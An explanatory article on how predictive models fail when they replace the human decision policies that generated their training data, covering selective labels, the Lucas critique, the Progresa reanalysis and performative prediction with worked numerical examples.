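# When AI systems replace the human oversight policies that produced their training data

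## How human decisions shape the data a model learns from

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use predictive models, which take the known facts of a case and estimate, for example, the probability that a borrower will default or a patient will die. These models learn from past cases, and people had usually acted on those cases before anyone recorded the outcome. For example, a doctor had treated the patient, or a loan officer had turned some applicants away. The records therefore show what happened when those people were making decisions. If the institution later hands their decisions to the model, they no longer influence the outcomes in the same way, and the patterns in the records may no longer hold.

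Ordinary testing gives little warning of this. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which developers fit a model to one set of examples and then judge it on new examples "from the very same process". A model can pass that test perfectly and still fail when the process changes, as it does when AI takes over the decisions from people.

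### Policies, training signals and replacement

In statistics, a policy is a rule that turns the facts of a case into a decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write it as a function π(X), where X is the recorded facts. D is the decision the institution made, and Y is the outcome.

The historical policy is how people made decisions while the training data accumulated. It often draws on information outside X, such as a caller's tone of voice. The training signal is the recorded outcomes, labels or decisions that developers fit the model to. The learned policy is the rule for acting that results when the trained model's output determines, or nearly determines, what happens. Replacement is the step at which the learned policy takes over decisions that people used to make under the historical policy.

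What a model learns depends on the choice of training signal. An outcome model predicts what happened in the case, while a decision-copying model predicts what the human did. The same records can often be used to train both. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and Lakkaraju used bail records to predict both judges' decisions and defendants' behaviour. Their results for the judges suggested that the judges were treating noise as information.

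Models trained on the same data can inherit opposite faults, depending on whether they copy human decisions or predict outcomes. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves this for a setting in which police officers search pedestrians for contraband and require less suspicion to search African Americans. A model that copies the search decisions reproduces the bias. But a model that predicts contraband among the people searched rates African Americans as lower risk, because biased officers search many of them on weak grounds and those searches find contraband less often. The result requires that officers act on cues missing from the records and that the records of what they found are accurate.

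Copying decisions is also a poor way to predict outcomes. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) tests how well a model fitted to past screening decisions predicts a later outcome, whether services followed. The model made larger errors than models fitted to the outcome itself, even though it had more inputs.

### Advice, threshold rules and full replacement

When a model only gives advice, the person who sees its output may ignore it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the historical policy carried on much as before.

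Under a fixed threshold rule, someone chooses a cut-off t in advance, and software acts on every case whose predicted risk R(X) exceeds t and does nothing in the rest. If the cases above the cut-off go to a human reviewer, the model has replaced people only for the cases below it. In full replacement, the model's output decides every case.

Some automatic rules involve no learned model. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept and lets software apply the rule. The ICO treats that as a human decision. But a lettings platform makes its own decision when it analyses a person's payment history and behaviour and then refuses them a lease.

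An organisation's description of its tool is a weak guide to whether the tool supports human decisions or makes them. For its report *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked at employers' use of automated recruitment tools, and most of the employers believed they were using decision support. In one case study, a manager reads the "green" candidates' answers carefully but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The test under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* is whether a human had meaningful involvement in taking the decision.

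The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar view of credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions. The court rejected that argument for cases where the lender draws strongly on the score, noting the finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The same reasoning applies to training data. Once people stop exercising judgement, the human policy that produced the data has ended, even if a person still formally issues the decisions.

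### An invented example: fraud checks at a bank

Suppose a bank handles 2,000 payments. Half are large payments to recipients the customer has never paid before, and human reviewers check every one. Forty of them are fraudulent. The reviewers stop 38, so the records show two losses, a rate of 0.2%. The other 1,000 are ordinary payments that nobody checks, and five of them end in losses, a rate of 0.5%.

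The bank fits a model to the recorded losses. It then ends human review and has the model hold any payment with a predicted risk above 1%. No payment has a predicted risk that high, so the bank releases them all.

| | Large payments to new payees | Ordinary payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraud attempts | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Frauds that reviewers stop | 38 | 0 | 38 |
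| Recorded losses | 2 (0.2%) | 5 (0.5%) | 7 |
| Model's predicted loss rate | 0.2% | 0.5% | |
| Losses after replacement | 40 (4%) | 5 (0.5%) | 45 |

Losses rise from 7 to 45, although both of the model's estimates matched its data exactly. The recorded loss rate for large payments was the fraud rate multiplied by the share of fraud that reviewers missed, or 4% × 5% = 0.2%. The model learned the 0.2% loss rate, but the bank needed the 4% fraud rate. In causal inference notation, the model estimated E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever people were doing at the time. The bank needed E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if nobody steps in.

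More data would not have helped, because a million payments handled the same way would only have made the 0.2% figure more precise. Deleting the stopped payments from the records would not have helped either, since two losses among the remaining 962 is still about 0.2%. Worse reviewers would have produced a better ranking. If they had stopped only 30 of the 40 frauds, the records would have shown a 1% loss rate, and the model would have ranked large payments as riskier than ordinary ones.

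A model trained to copy the reviewers' decisions would correctly rank large payments as riskier than ordinary ones, because reviewers stopped 3.8% of large payments and no ordinary ones. But with payment type as its only input, it could not distinguish the 38 large payments that reviewers stopped from the rest. Under the same 1% cut-off, it would hold all 1,000 large payments, 960 of them legitimate. It would also learn nothing about the five frauds that no reviewer looked at.

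### AUROC and calibration

Evaluations of predictive models rely heavily on two measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a model with no ability to tell the cases apart gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For example, a model might give two fraudulent payments scores of 90% and 40%, and three honest ones scores of 50%, 20% and 10%. The fraudulent payment has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one fraudulent and one honest payment, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

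Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 payments a 5% risk of fraud, about ten should be fraudulent. A model can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian-cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but using those probabilities would steer even women at extreme risk away from advanced surgery.

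The bank's model has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.61, counting ties as half, on the bank's own records. After the model replaces the reviewers, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.30, well below chance, and large payments produce losses at twenty times the predicted rate. Van Calster and colleagues warn that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model is fit to guide decisions, because these measures do not account for the consequences of different errors. The bank has a different problem, which is that both measures were calculated on payments that reviewers had already screened.

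The closest real counterpart comes from child welfare. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They fitted one model to all the calls to predict whether someone would refer the family again within six months. They fitted another only to calls nobody investigated, to estimate the risk when the agency does nothing.

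The all-calls model looked better when judged on recorded outcomes, but it gave higher risk scores to families whom workers had screened out than to those whose children the agency later removed. When Coston and colleagues used the scores to predict removal from the home, the all-calls model had an AUROC of 0.48, against 0.62 for the other model. If half of all calls were investigated, as they were at the time, the all-calls model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, while the other model would have sent 73% of them to investigation.

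The study did not use either model to make decisions at the hotline, so these results are projections. Removal is also a human decision, so the test partly measures agreement with social workers. Estimating the risk if a call is not investigated requires assuming that the records include every factor that influenced both the call workers' decisions and the outcome. Coston and colleagues describe this assumption as untestable.

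### Six ways replacement can break a model

1. Recorded outcomes include the effect of what humans did. The bank's large payments looked safe because reviewers had made them safe, and a well-known pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

2. Outcomes are missing where humans said no. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, a problem known as selective labels; *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

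3. Inputs that humans created disappear. The Allegheny data include call workers' own ratings of risk and danger, and a system that answered the calls without them would have to do without those ratings.

4. Other people change their behaviour. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, imagine a patient who knows that a "high-risk" label brings extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms to get it. Lenders' behaviour can shift as well, as it did before the failure of subprime default models.

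5. New training data come from the model itself, one form of what researchers call performativity. If the bank's model began to hold every large payment, the next year's records would show no losses among them, and a model fitted to those records would rate them as safe again.

6. Human skill and fresh human labels run down. After some years without reviewers, the bank has no recent examples of a person spotting a fraud and few staff who could supply them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that extended use of AI wears away the very abilities that oversight depends on.

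Altered outcomes, missing outcomes and lost inputs cause damage from the day of the handover. The effects of changes in behaviour, self-generated data and fading skill build up over months or years, so a short trial can miss them.

A fraud model at the payments company Stripe removed fraud from the data used to train its successor. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how Stripe retrained with the same method and inputs a year after the first model began blocking payments. The new model did much worse, first in validation and then in production. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat did not think that explained so large a drop.

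### Proofs, simulations, records and experiments

Proof is one of four forms of evidence about replacement. A proof like Rambachan and Roth's holds wherever its assumptions do, but it doesn't show how many real institutions meet those assumptions.

Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases, so they knew what would have happened under either decision. Without treatment, 40% of the cases would have ended badly, but only 17% did in the "recorded" data. When they checked the usual test against the known outcomes, it had again favoured the wrong model. But they chose the strength of the treatment themselves, so the size of the error is weak evidence of how large it would be at an actual agency.

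Records from real institutions show only the outcome that followed the decision actually made in each case. Estimating what would have happened under the other decision requires assumptions that, as Hardt and Recht stress, cannot be verified from the data alone. For example, the estimate can be wrong if a judge responded to a defendant's demeanour, which no file records.

An experiment avoids this problem by assigning cases at random. If the invented bank sent 500 of its large payments to reviewers and 500 to the model, it could expect about one loss in the first group and twenty in the second. Stripe addressed the problem with a small permanent experiment of this sort. In the simplest version that Manapat describes, the company lets through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, then counts each of them twenty times in training. This allows some fraud that Stripe could have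 stopped, and a hospital or a child-welfare agency can seldom accept the equivalent harm.

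## The Lucas critique

In the 1960s and 1970s, governments used large statistical models of the economy to help choose policies. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such a model could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy. Households and firms behaved as they did in the data partly because of the policy then in force, so a new policy would change their behaviour and, with it, the relationships in the model. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

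### The formal statement

The standard method described the economy in period t by a set of variables y(t), such as output and prices, and the government's choices by x(t), such as tax rates. Economists then estimated a relation

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where ε(t) is a random shock and θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, they put two different paths of x into the fitted relation and looked at the results. This works only if θ stays the same whichever path the government picks.

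Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions, and that people make those decisions with an eye to future taxes and prices. He therefore treated a policy as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where λ stands for the settings of the rule and η(t) for random departures from it. The economy then follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

A change in λ now changes both x, which the old method allowed for, and θ, which the old method held fixed.

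Accurate forecasts under one policy rule do not show that a model will hold under another, because we would expect θ to stay stable while the rule is unchanged. Lucas also noticed that forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They kept re-estimating their equations, adjusted the intercepts after a run of errors, and rarely checked their models against data from before 1947.

When a model replaces human decision-makers, the historical policy is one value of λ and the learned policy is another. All the training data come from the historical policy, so they can show θ only at that value of λ.

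### A worked example: inflation and output

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency of output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. Some economists took it to mean that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's account, each seller sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. A rise in that price may mean that customers want more of the product, in which case it pays to produce more. It may also be ordinary inflation, in which case it doesn't. Sellers compare the rise with the inflation they expected, and so

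output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and in a year with no inflation, it is 1% below. An economist who cannot observe expectations finds that the line "output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1" fits the data perfectly.

The government now holds inflation at 4% permanently. The fitted line predicts output 1% above trend every year, which is correct as long as people expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 4%, output is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0% above trend. The intercept has moved from −1 to −2, and more years of data from the old policy would not have revealed that this would happen.

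The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, b equals β × τ²/(τ² + σ²), where β measures how readily sellers respond, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If β, τ² and σ² all equal 1, b is 0.5. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic and σ² rises to 3, b falls to 0.25, because sellers now attribute most price rises to inflation.

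Lucas used a tax credit for investment to show how large such errors might be. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy its machines now. With an interest rate of 14% and depreciation of 15%, a credit that is typically on for one year and then off for five would shift investment about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied. Lucas expected a smaller ratio once the calculation allowed for realistic delays, so the figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

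People may also adapt at once. If a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, households barely cut their spending, so the share of disposable income they spend jumps immediately. Lucas thought such responses were predictable only when people understand the new rule. If a policy changes without any announced pattern, people discover the change gradually, and nobody can predict how they will behave in the meantime. People are in the same position when an institution they deal with hands decisions to a model without telling them.

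### Autonomy, the older idea

Lucas said that others had anticipated most of his criticisms, and in a footnote he credited the economist Jacob Marschak in particular. The central concept, autonomy, goes back further. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained this with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could measure very precisely how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. That relation would break down if any part of the engine changed, but the laws of mechanics behind it would still hold.

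In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a speaker similarly said that an underlying parameter may carry over from one economic regime to the next when the expected value of y for a given x does not. Most predictive models estimate that expected value. At the invented bank, it was the 0.2% loss rate on large payments. The 4% fraud rate was more autonomous, because removing the reviewers would not by itself change it.

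Marschak observed that answering a policy question often requires only some combination of the underlying parameters, a lesson economists now call Marschak's maxim. Vansteenberghe notes in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) that such combinations are often much easier to estimate than each parameter separately. The bank needs only the fraud rate, not a theory of why people commit fraud, and it could get that rate by dividing the recorded loss rate by the share of frauds that reviewers miss (0.2% ÷ 5% = 4%). The maxim works best for policy changes close to ones that have already happened.

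### When nobody adapts

In Lucas's examples, the relation fails because people revise their expectations. A model can also fail when everyone behaves as before, because its training data included the effect of an action that has now stopped.

In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) rewrite Lucas's equations in a way that makes it easy to see how an estimated coefficient depends on policy. Let y be the gap between inflation and its target, and i the central bank's interest rate, measured from its normal level. Next year's gap is Ay + Bi, plus a shock, and the bank sets i = Fy. Regressing next year's gap on this year's therefore gives the coefficient A + BF. If A is 0.9, B is −0.5 and F is 0.8, that coefficient is 0.5, and inflation seems to settle down quickly by itself. When the bank stops responding, F is zero and the coefficient becomes 0.9,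 even though the equation contains no expectations.

The two failures need different remedies. Without reviewers, the bank's losses on large payments rise from 2 to 40, which it could have predicted from the share of fraud that reviewers missed. If fraudsters then learn that the checks are gone and triple their attempts, losses reach 120. The bank could not have predicted that change in behavior from records made while reviewers were in place.

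Xu (2026) formalizes the same division in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*. A model that has learned how an action affects the next state can predict under a new policy once the user replaces the old actions with the new ones, but a model that has learned only the combined effect of the old policy and the economy cannot. Even the first kind fails for variables that depend on expectations, such as prices, because they shift with the whole future course of policy, not only today's action.

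A new policy can change more than people's expectations. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) gives the example of a new fuel tax. Drivers buy less fuel because it costs more. They may cut back further because the tax makes them fear hard times or care more about the environment, or because anger at the government grows into a boycott. Past data on prices and consumption, from years with no such tax, would not show these further effects.

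The Lucas critique proper covers one of the six ways replacement can break a model: changes in other people's behaviour. The older idea of autonomy also covers recorded outcomes that include the effect of what humans did. Neither helps much with outcomes that nobody recorded, inputs that disappear or staff who lose their skills. Training data that come from the model itself are a borderline case. Chatelain and Ralf recount that Kydland and Prescott described in 1977 a policymaker who re-estimates the economy after every change of rule and then picks a new rule, each time wrongly assuming that the estimates will hold. The theory of performative prediction later formalised such loops.

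### Policy changes too small to notice

Christopher Sims, an econometrician, replied in the early 1980s that governments seldom adopt a wholly new rule. Most decisions are moves within a rule that people already know, and past data contain many such moves. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this reply in 2003, arguing that if a central bank departs from its usual behaviour by no more than it often has before, people have no reason to suspect a new rule, and the old estimates should hold.

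Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, accept this for modest changes over short periods and show how quickly a plan can exceed those limits. They calculated the best two-year path for the US interest rate as of early 2006, using data up to the end of 2005. To follow that path through unexpected rate changes, the Federal Reserve would have had to surprise the public by a large amount several quarters in a row. They concede that this makes it less credible to assume the public would keep being surprised.

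A small trial is often a modest change, but full replacement is not, because it alters every decision and is meant to last. If the bank let a model handle 1% of its large payments, fraudsters would probably not notice, and the bank would get a fair estimate of its losses when nobody adapts. For the same reason, it would learn nothing about what fraudsters would do after a full handover.

According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's own method of comparing rules is open to the Lucas critique, because people who have seen one rule replaced may expect the next to be replaced too. Chatelain and Ralf argue that Lucas overstated the difficulty of separating A, B and F. Economists can separate them if they find something that changed the policy for reasons unconnected with the economy, though they rarely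 find one.

### Tests of how much it matters

The usual test is for a property called superexogeneity, which an equation has if its coefficients stay the same when the process that generates its inputs changes. Economists find a date when policy changed, such as the arrival of a central banker who was tougher on inflation, and check whether the coefficients are the same before and after. If they are, the critique did not matter for that equation and that policy change.

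The results conflict, as Vansteenberghe's survey shows. Lindé (2001) found that in samples of realistic size, the test cannot detect the problem even when it exists. Rudebusch (2005) found that the critique had modest practical importance for models of monetary policy, and thought weak tests were unlikely to explain the result. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) compared equations that include people's expectations of the future with equations that use only past values. According to Lucas's argument, the first kind should hold up better when policy changes, but some of them were less stable.

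Coefficients can also be stable by coincidence. Chatelain and Ralf point out that A + BF may stay the same while its parts change. In the example above, the sum was 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If A fell to 0.7 and the central bank halved its response to 0.4, the sum would still be 0.5, and a test on the fitted coefficient would not detect either change.

The Phillips curve offers some evidence on the other side. McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2020 that its measured slope flattened because central banks had become better at stabilising inflation. The bank's reviewers distorted its records in the same way. Such distortion is a failure of autonomy, but it can occur without anyone revising their expectations, so it is weaker support for Lucas's particular mechanism.

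All these tests can cover only past changes of policy. Engle, Hendry and Richard, who defined superexogeneity in 1983, wrote that data can refute it for those changes but that it remains a conjecture for all others. This matters for replacement because an institution that hands its decisions to a model for the first time has no earlier handover to test. It can learn something from other institutions, and researchers have tested the critique on mortgage records, but it must then assume that the findings transfer to its own setting.

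How much people adapt probably depends on what they stand to gain. A fraudster, for example, has more reason to study a bank's model than most patients have to study a hospital's. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that the critique is a key problem for AI that helps authorities prevent or manage financial crises, because banks will respond to whatever the authorities do. They think it is generally not a problem in routine supervision, where data are plentiful and the rules change slowly. This distinction rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it seems reasonable.

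### The Progresa reanalysis

The critique suggests that a model with no theory of behaviour should do badly when policy changes. Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, tested this on Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. Between 1997 and 1999 the programme ran a randomised experiment in 506 villages, 320 of which received payments worth about a quarter of average household income.

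Todd and Wolpin had already used the experiment in 2006 to test a structural model of how parents weigh schooling against a child's earnings. Chen trained five machine-learning models on children whose families had received no payments, then used them to predict 1998 school attendance among children whose families had received payments. Across eight groups of children, the machine-learning models had average errors of 2.15 to 2.54 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice, at least for cash transfers of this kind.

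The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. Two of the five methods, the decision trees CART and C4.5, produced models that do not reflect the payment at all. Both still had a lower average error than the structural model, so a low error here is not evidence that a model can predict how families respond to the payment.

The ranking also depends on the two smallest groups, girls and boys aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The structural model's attendance predictions were off by 7.2 points for these girls and 8.4 for these boys, but Todd and Wolpin's sample contained only 66 of the girls and 96 of the boys. The structural model's average error over the other six groups was 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the best machine-learning model.

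A government would mainly want to know how much the payments raised attendance. Chen's figures for girls aged 12 to 15 allow a rough comparison of the villages with and without payments in 1998:

| Attendance in 1998, girls aged 12–15 | Without payments | With payments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, Chen's sample | 67.3% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| CART | 73.7% | 80.3% | 6.6 |
| C4.5 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 6.7 |
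| LASSO | 78.3% | 79.6% | 1.3 |
| Random forest | 68.7% | 82.0% | 13.3 |
| AdaBoost | 73.7% | 81.6% | 7.9 |
| Actual, Todd and Wolpin's sample | 66.5% | 74.4% | 7.9 |
| Structural model | 61.8% | 74.9% | 13.1 |

LASSO, a form of regression, predicted attendance to within four points for girls who received payments, but only because it overestimated attendance everywhere. It predicted almost no difference between the two sets of villages. CART and C4.5 predicted gaps of nearly seven points without taking the payments into account, so those gaps must come from other differences between the girls. The structural model did not do well here either, overstating the gap by about five points. The actual gap also reflects more than the programme's effect, because girls in the villages due to receive payments already attended more in 1997.

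Chen also simulated each family's decisions from the year of marriage onwards, so errors accumulated from year to year. The structural model stayed within roughly 10 points of actual attendance, while some machine-learning predictions missed by more than 30. Chen attributed the larger errors to poor predictions of income, pregnancy and school failure, which fed into the predictions of attendance.

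The reanalysis shows that a model can stay accurate for a year after a large policy change. But Progresa did not remove a human decision-maker whose work had shaped the earlier data. Parents made the decisions about school both before and after the programme began, with more money at stake afterwards. The experiment therefore tests whether changed incentives make predictions less accurate, and has no bearing on what happens when a hidden action stops.

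### Which comparisons past data can support

Thomas Sargent showed in 1976 that two models of an economy can fit the data equally well under the current policy but make different predictions about a new one. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) rechecks a recent example, in which two model economies behave identically under one interest-rate rule but diverge when the central bank stops responding to output. One of the models has an extra channel linking firms' borrowing to their costs. The note corrects some of the published numbers, but the divergence remains. An economist with data only from the first rule, however much, could not have known which model to trust.

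The data economists need depend on whether the new policy is a surprise or is announced in advance. Kitagawa and Martinalli show that if the policy surprises people each period, economists only need to know how the economy responds to one kind of unexpected policy move. If the policy is announced in advance, economists also need to know how people respond to news about future policy, which requires data on several distinct kinds of past surprise. This difference changed the advice in the 2006 exercise, where a rule based on the best single estimates recommended much higher interest rates if the policy came as a surprise, and a path with a different shape and sign if the Federal Reserve announced it.

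Theory can sometimes stand in for missing data. Xu trained neural networks on simulated economies and found that they matched the old policy closely but broke down after shocks far larger than usual. Training the same networks on simulated data from other policies as well cut their errors by a factor of 10 to 280 when a new policy took the economy into unfamiliar conditions. However, the same economic models supplied both the extra training data and the correct answers, so an institution that tried this would be relying on its theory being right.

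*Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) uses Progresa to study how large payments should be, and which children they should be for, to get the most children through secondary school. The original experiment tried only one schedule of payments and did not run long enough to observe completion, so the paper uses a model of families' choices to estimate how other schedules would affect it, and then to design a second round of the experiment. Compared with repeating the original design, the new one cuts the expected shortfall from the best possible policy by up to 70%.

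A system that learns from its own decisions may never discover that its estimates are wrong unless it deliberately experiments. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses an action x, observes an outcome equal to a + bx plus noise, and updates its estimates of a and b. For example, a lender might set an interest rate each month and observe how many borrowers default. As the lender settles on one rate, it sees outcomes only at that rate, and many combinations of a and b fit those outcomes equally well. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the decision-maker fails to learn the true values even with the right form of model and unlimited data. The result applies to decision-makers who always choose what currently looks best and never experiment, which the paper describes as natural behavior for automated systems,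 including AI agents.

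## Performative stability and repeated retraining

An institution that has handed its decisions to a model will usually retrain the model when its accuracy slips or newer data arrive. The new data come from a period when the model was making the decisions. The retrained model changes the decisions again, which changes the data for the next round. Kydland and Prescott described the same loop in a policymaker who chose each new rule from estimates made under the last one.

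*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) models the loop mathematically. It examines when repeated retraining converges and whether the resulting model is a good one.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ now stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. For a lender using θ, D(θ) covers who applies, what they put on the form and whether they repay. Like θ(λ) in Lucas's argument, D(θ) describes how behaviour depends on the rule in force.

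A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z, for example by the squared difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. A model is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model has a lower average loss on the resulting data.

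An institution can check stability with its own records. Optimality is harder to establish because those records do not generally show how any other model would perform once deployed, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023).

Perdomo and colleagues formalise retraining as repeated risk minimisation. The institution deploys a model, collects the data that follow, and replaces the model with whichever one has the lowest average loss on those data. A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure, since retraining returns the same model.

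### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each flip has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the actual chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the influence of X itself and ε is the influence of the forecast.

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Before anyone issues forecasts, the chance of heads when X = 1 is 70%, so the best fit is θ = 0.20. Deploying that model raises the chance to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 74%, and retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. Each new θ equals μ plus the product of ε and the previous θ, so the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At θ = 0.25, a forecast of 75% produces heads 75% of the time, so retraining no longer changes θ.

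The optimal model is further out, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. With squared error as the loss, the three models compare as follows:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit to the old data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is badly calibrated, but it has the lowest loss because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. An institution that retrained on the latest data would not keep this model, because 77% of the recorded flips would be heads and the next forecast would be lower.

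A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model whose predictions of high readmission risk prompt follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. In the coin example, this corresponds to a negative ε. With ε = −0.2, retraining gives 0.20, 0.16 and 0.168, overshooting by less each time, and settles at 0.167.

### Why weak responses lead to convergence

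To say how strongly data respond to a model, Perdomo and colleagues define sensitivity. The map D is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. If every applicant's reported debt shifts by 3 units, W₁ is 3, and if one applicant in ten shifts by 3 units, W₁ is 0.3. For the coin, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes 2% of the outcomes, so W₁ is 0.02. Dividing by the 0.1 change in θ gives a sensitivity of 0.2.

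The theorem also requires the loss function to be strongly convex and smooth. The strong convexity constant, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss in θ, so when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as θ moves away from the best model for the data. The smoothness constant, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit change in θ or in the data. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

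The proof compares two models a distance d apart. By the definition of sensitivity, their data differ by at most εd. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, the lowest point of the loss can move by at most βεd/γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning it brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

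For the coin, β and γ both equal 2 and the factor is 0.2, so the distance from the stable model falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002. Three rounds remove 99% of the initial distance, but with a factor of 0.95 it can take 90 rounds. Because retraining never exactly reaches the stable model, in practice developers stop once the updates fall below a chosen size, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

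Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by attaching a range to each prediction, chosen so that the range contains the true outcome with a set probability. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the constant that governs convergence also determines whether this guarantee is achievable once retraining has settled.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.08.

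### When retraining does not converge

The limit γ/β is exact because convergence can fail as soon as ε reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues show this with an example in which the model predicts θ and the outcome is 1 + εθ. With squared error, β equals γ, so the limit is 1. If ε is 0.5, retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. If ε is 1.5, it gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 and grows without bound. The second case also has a stable model, at 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

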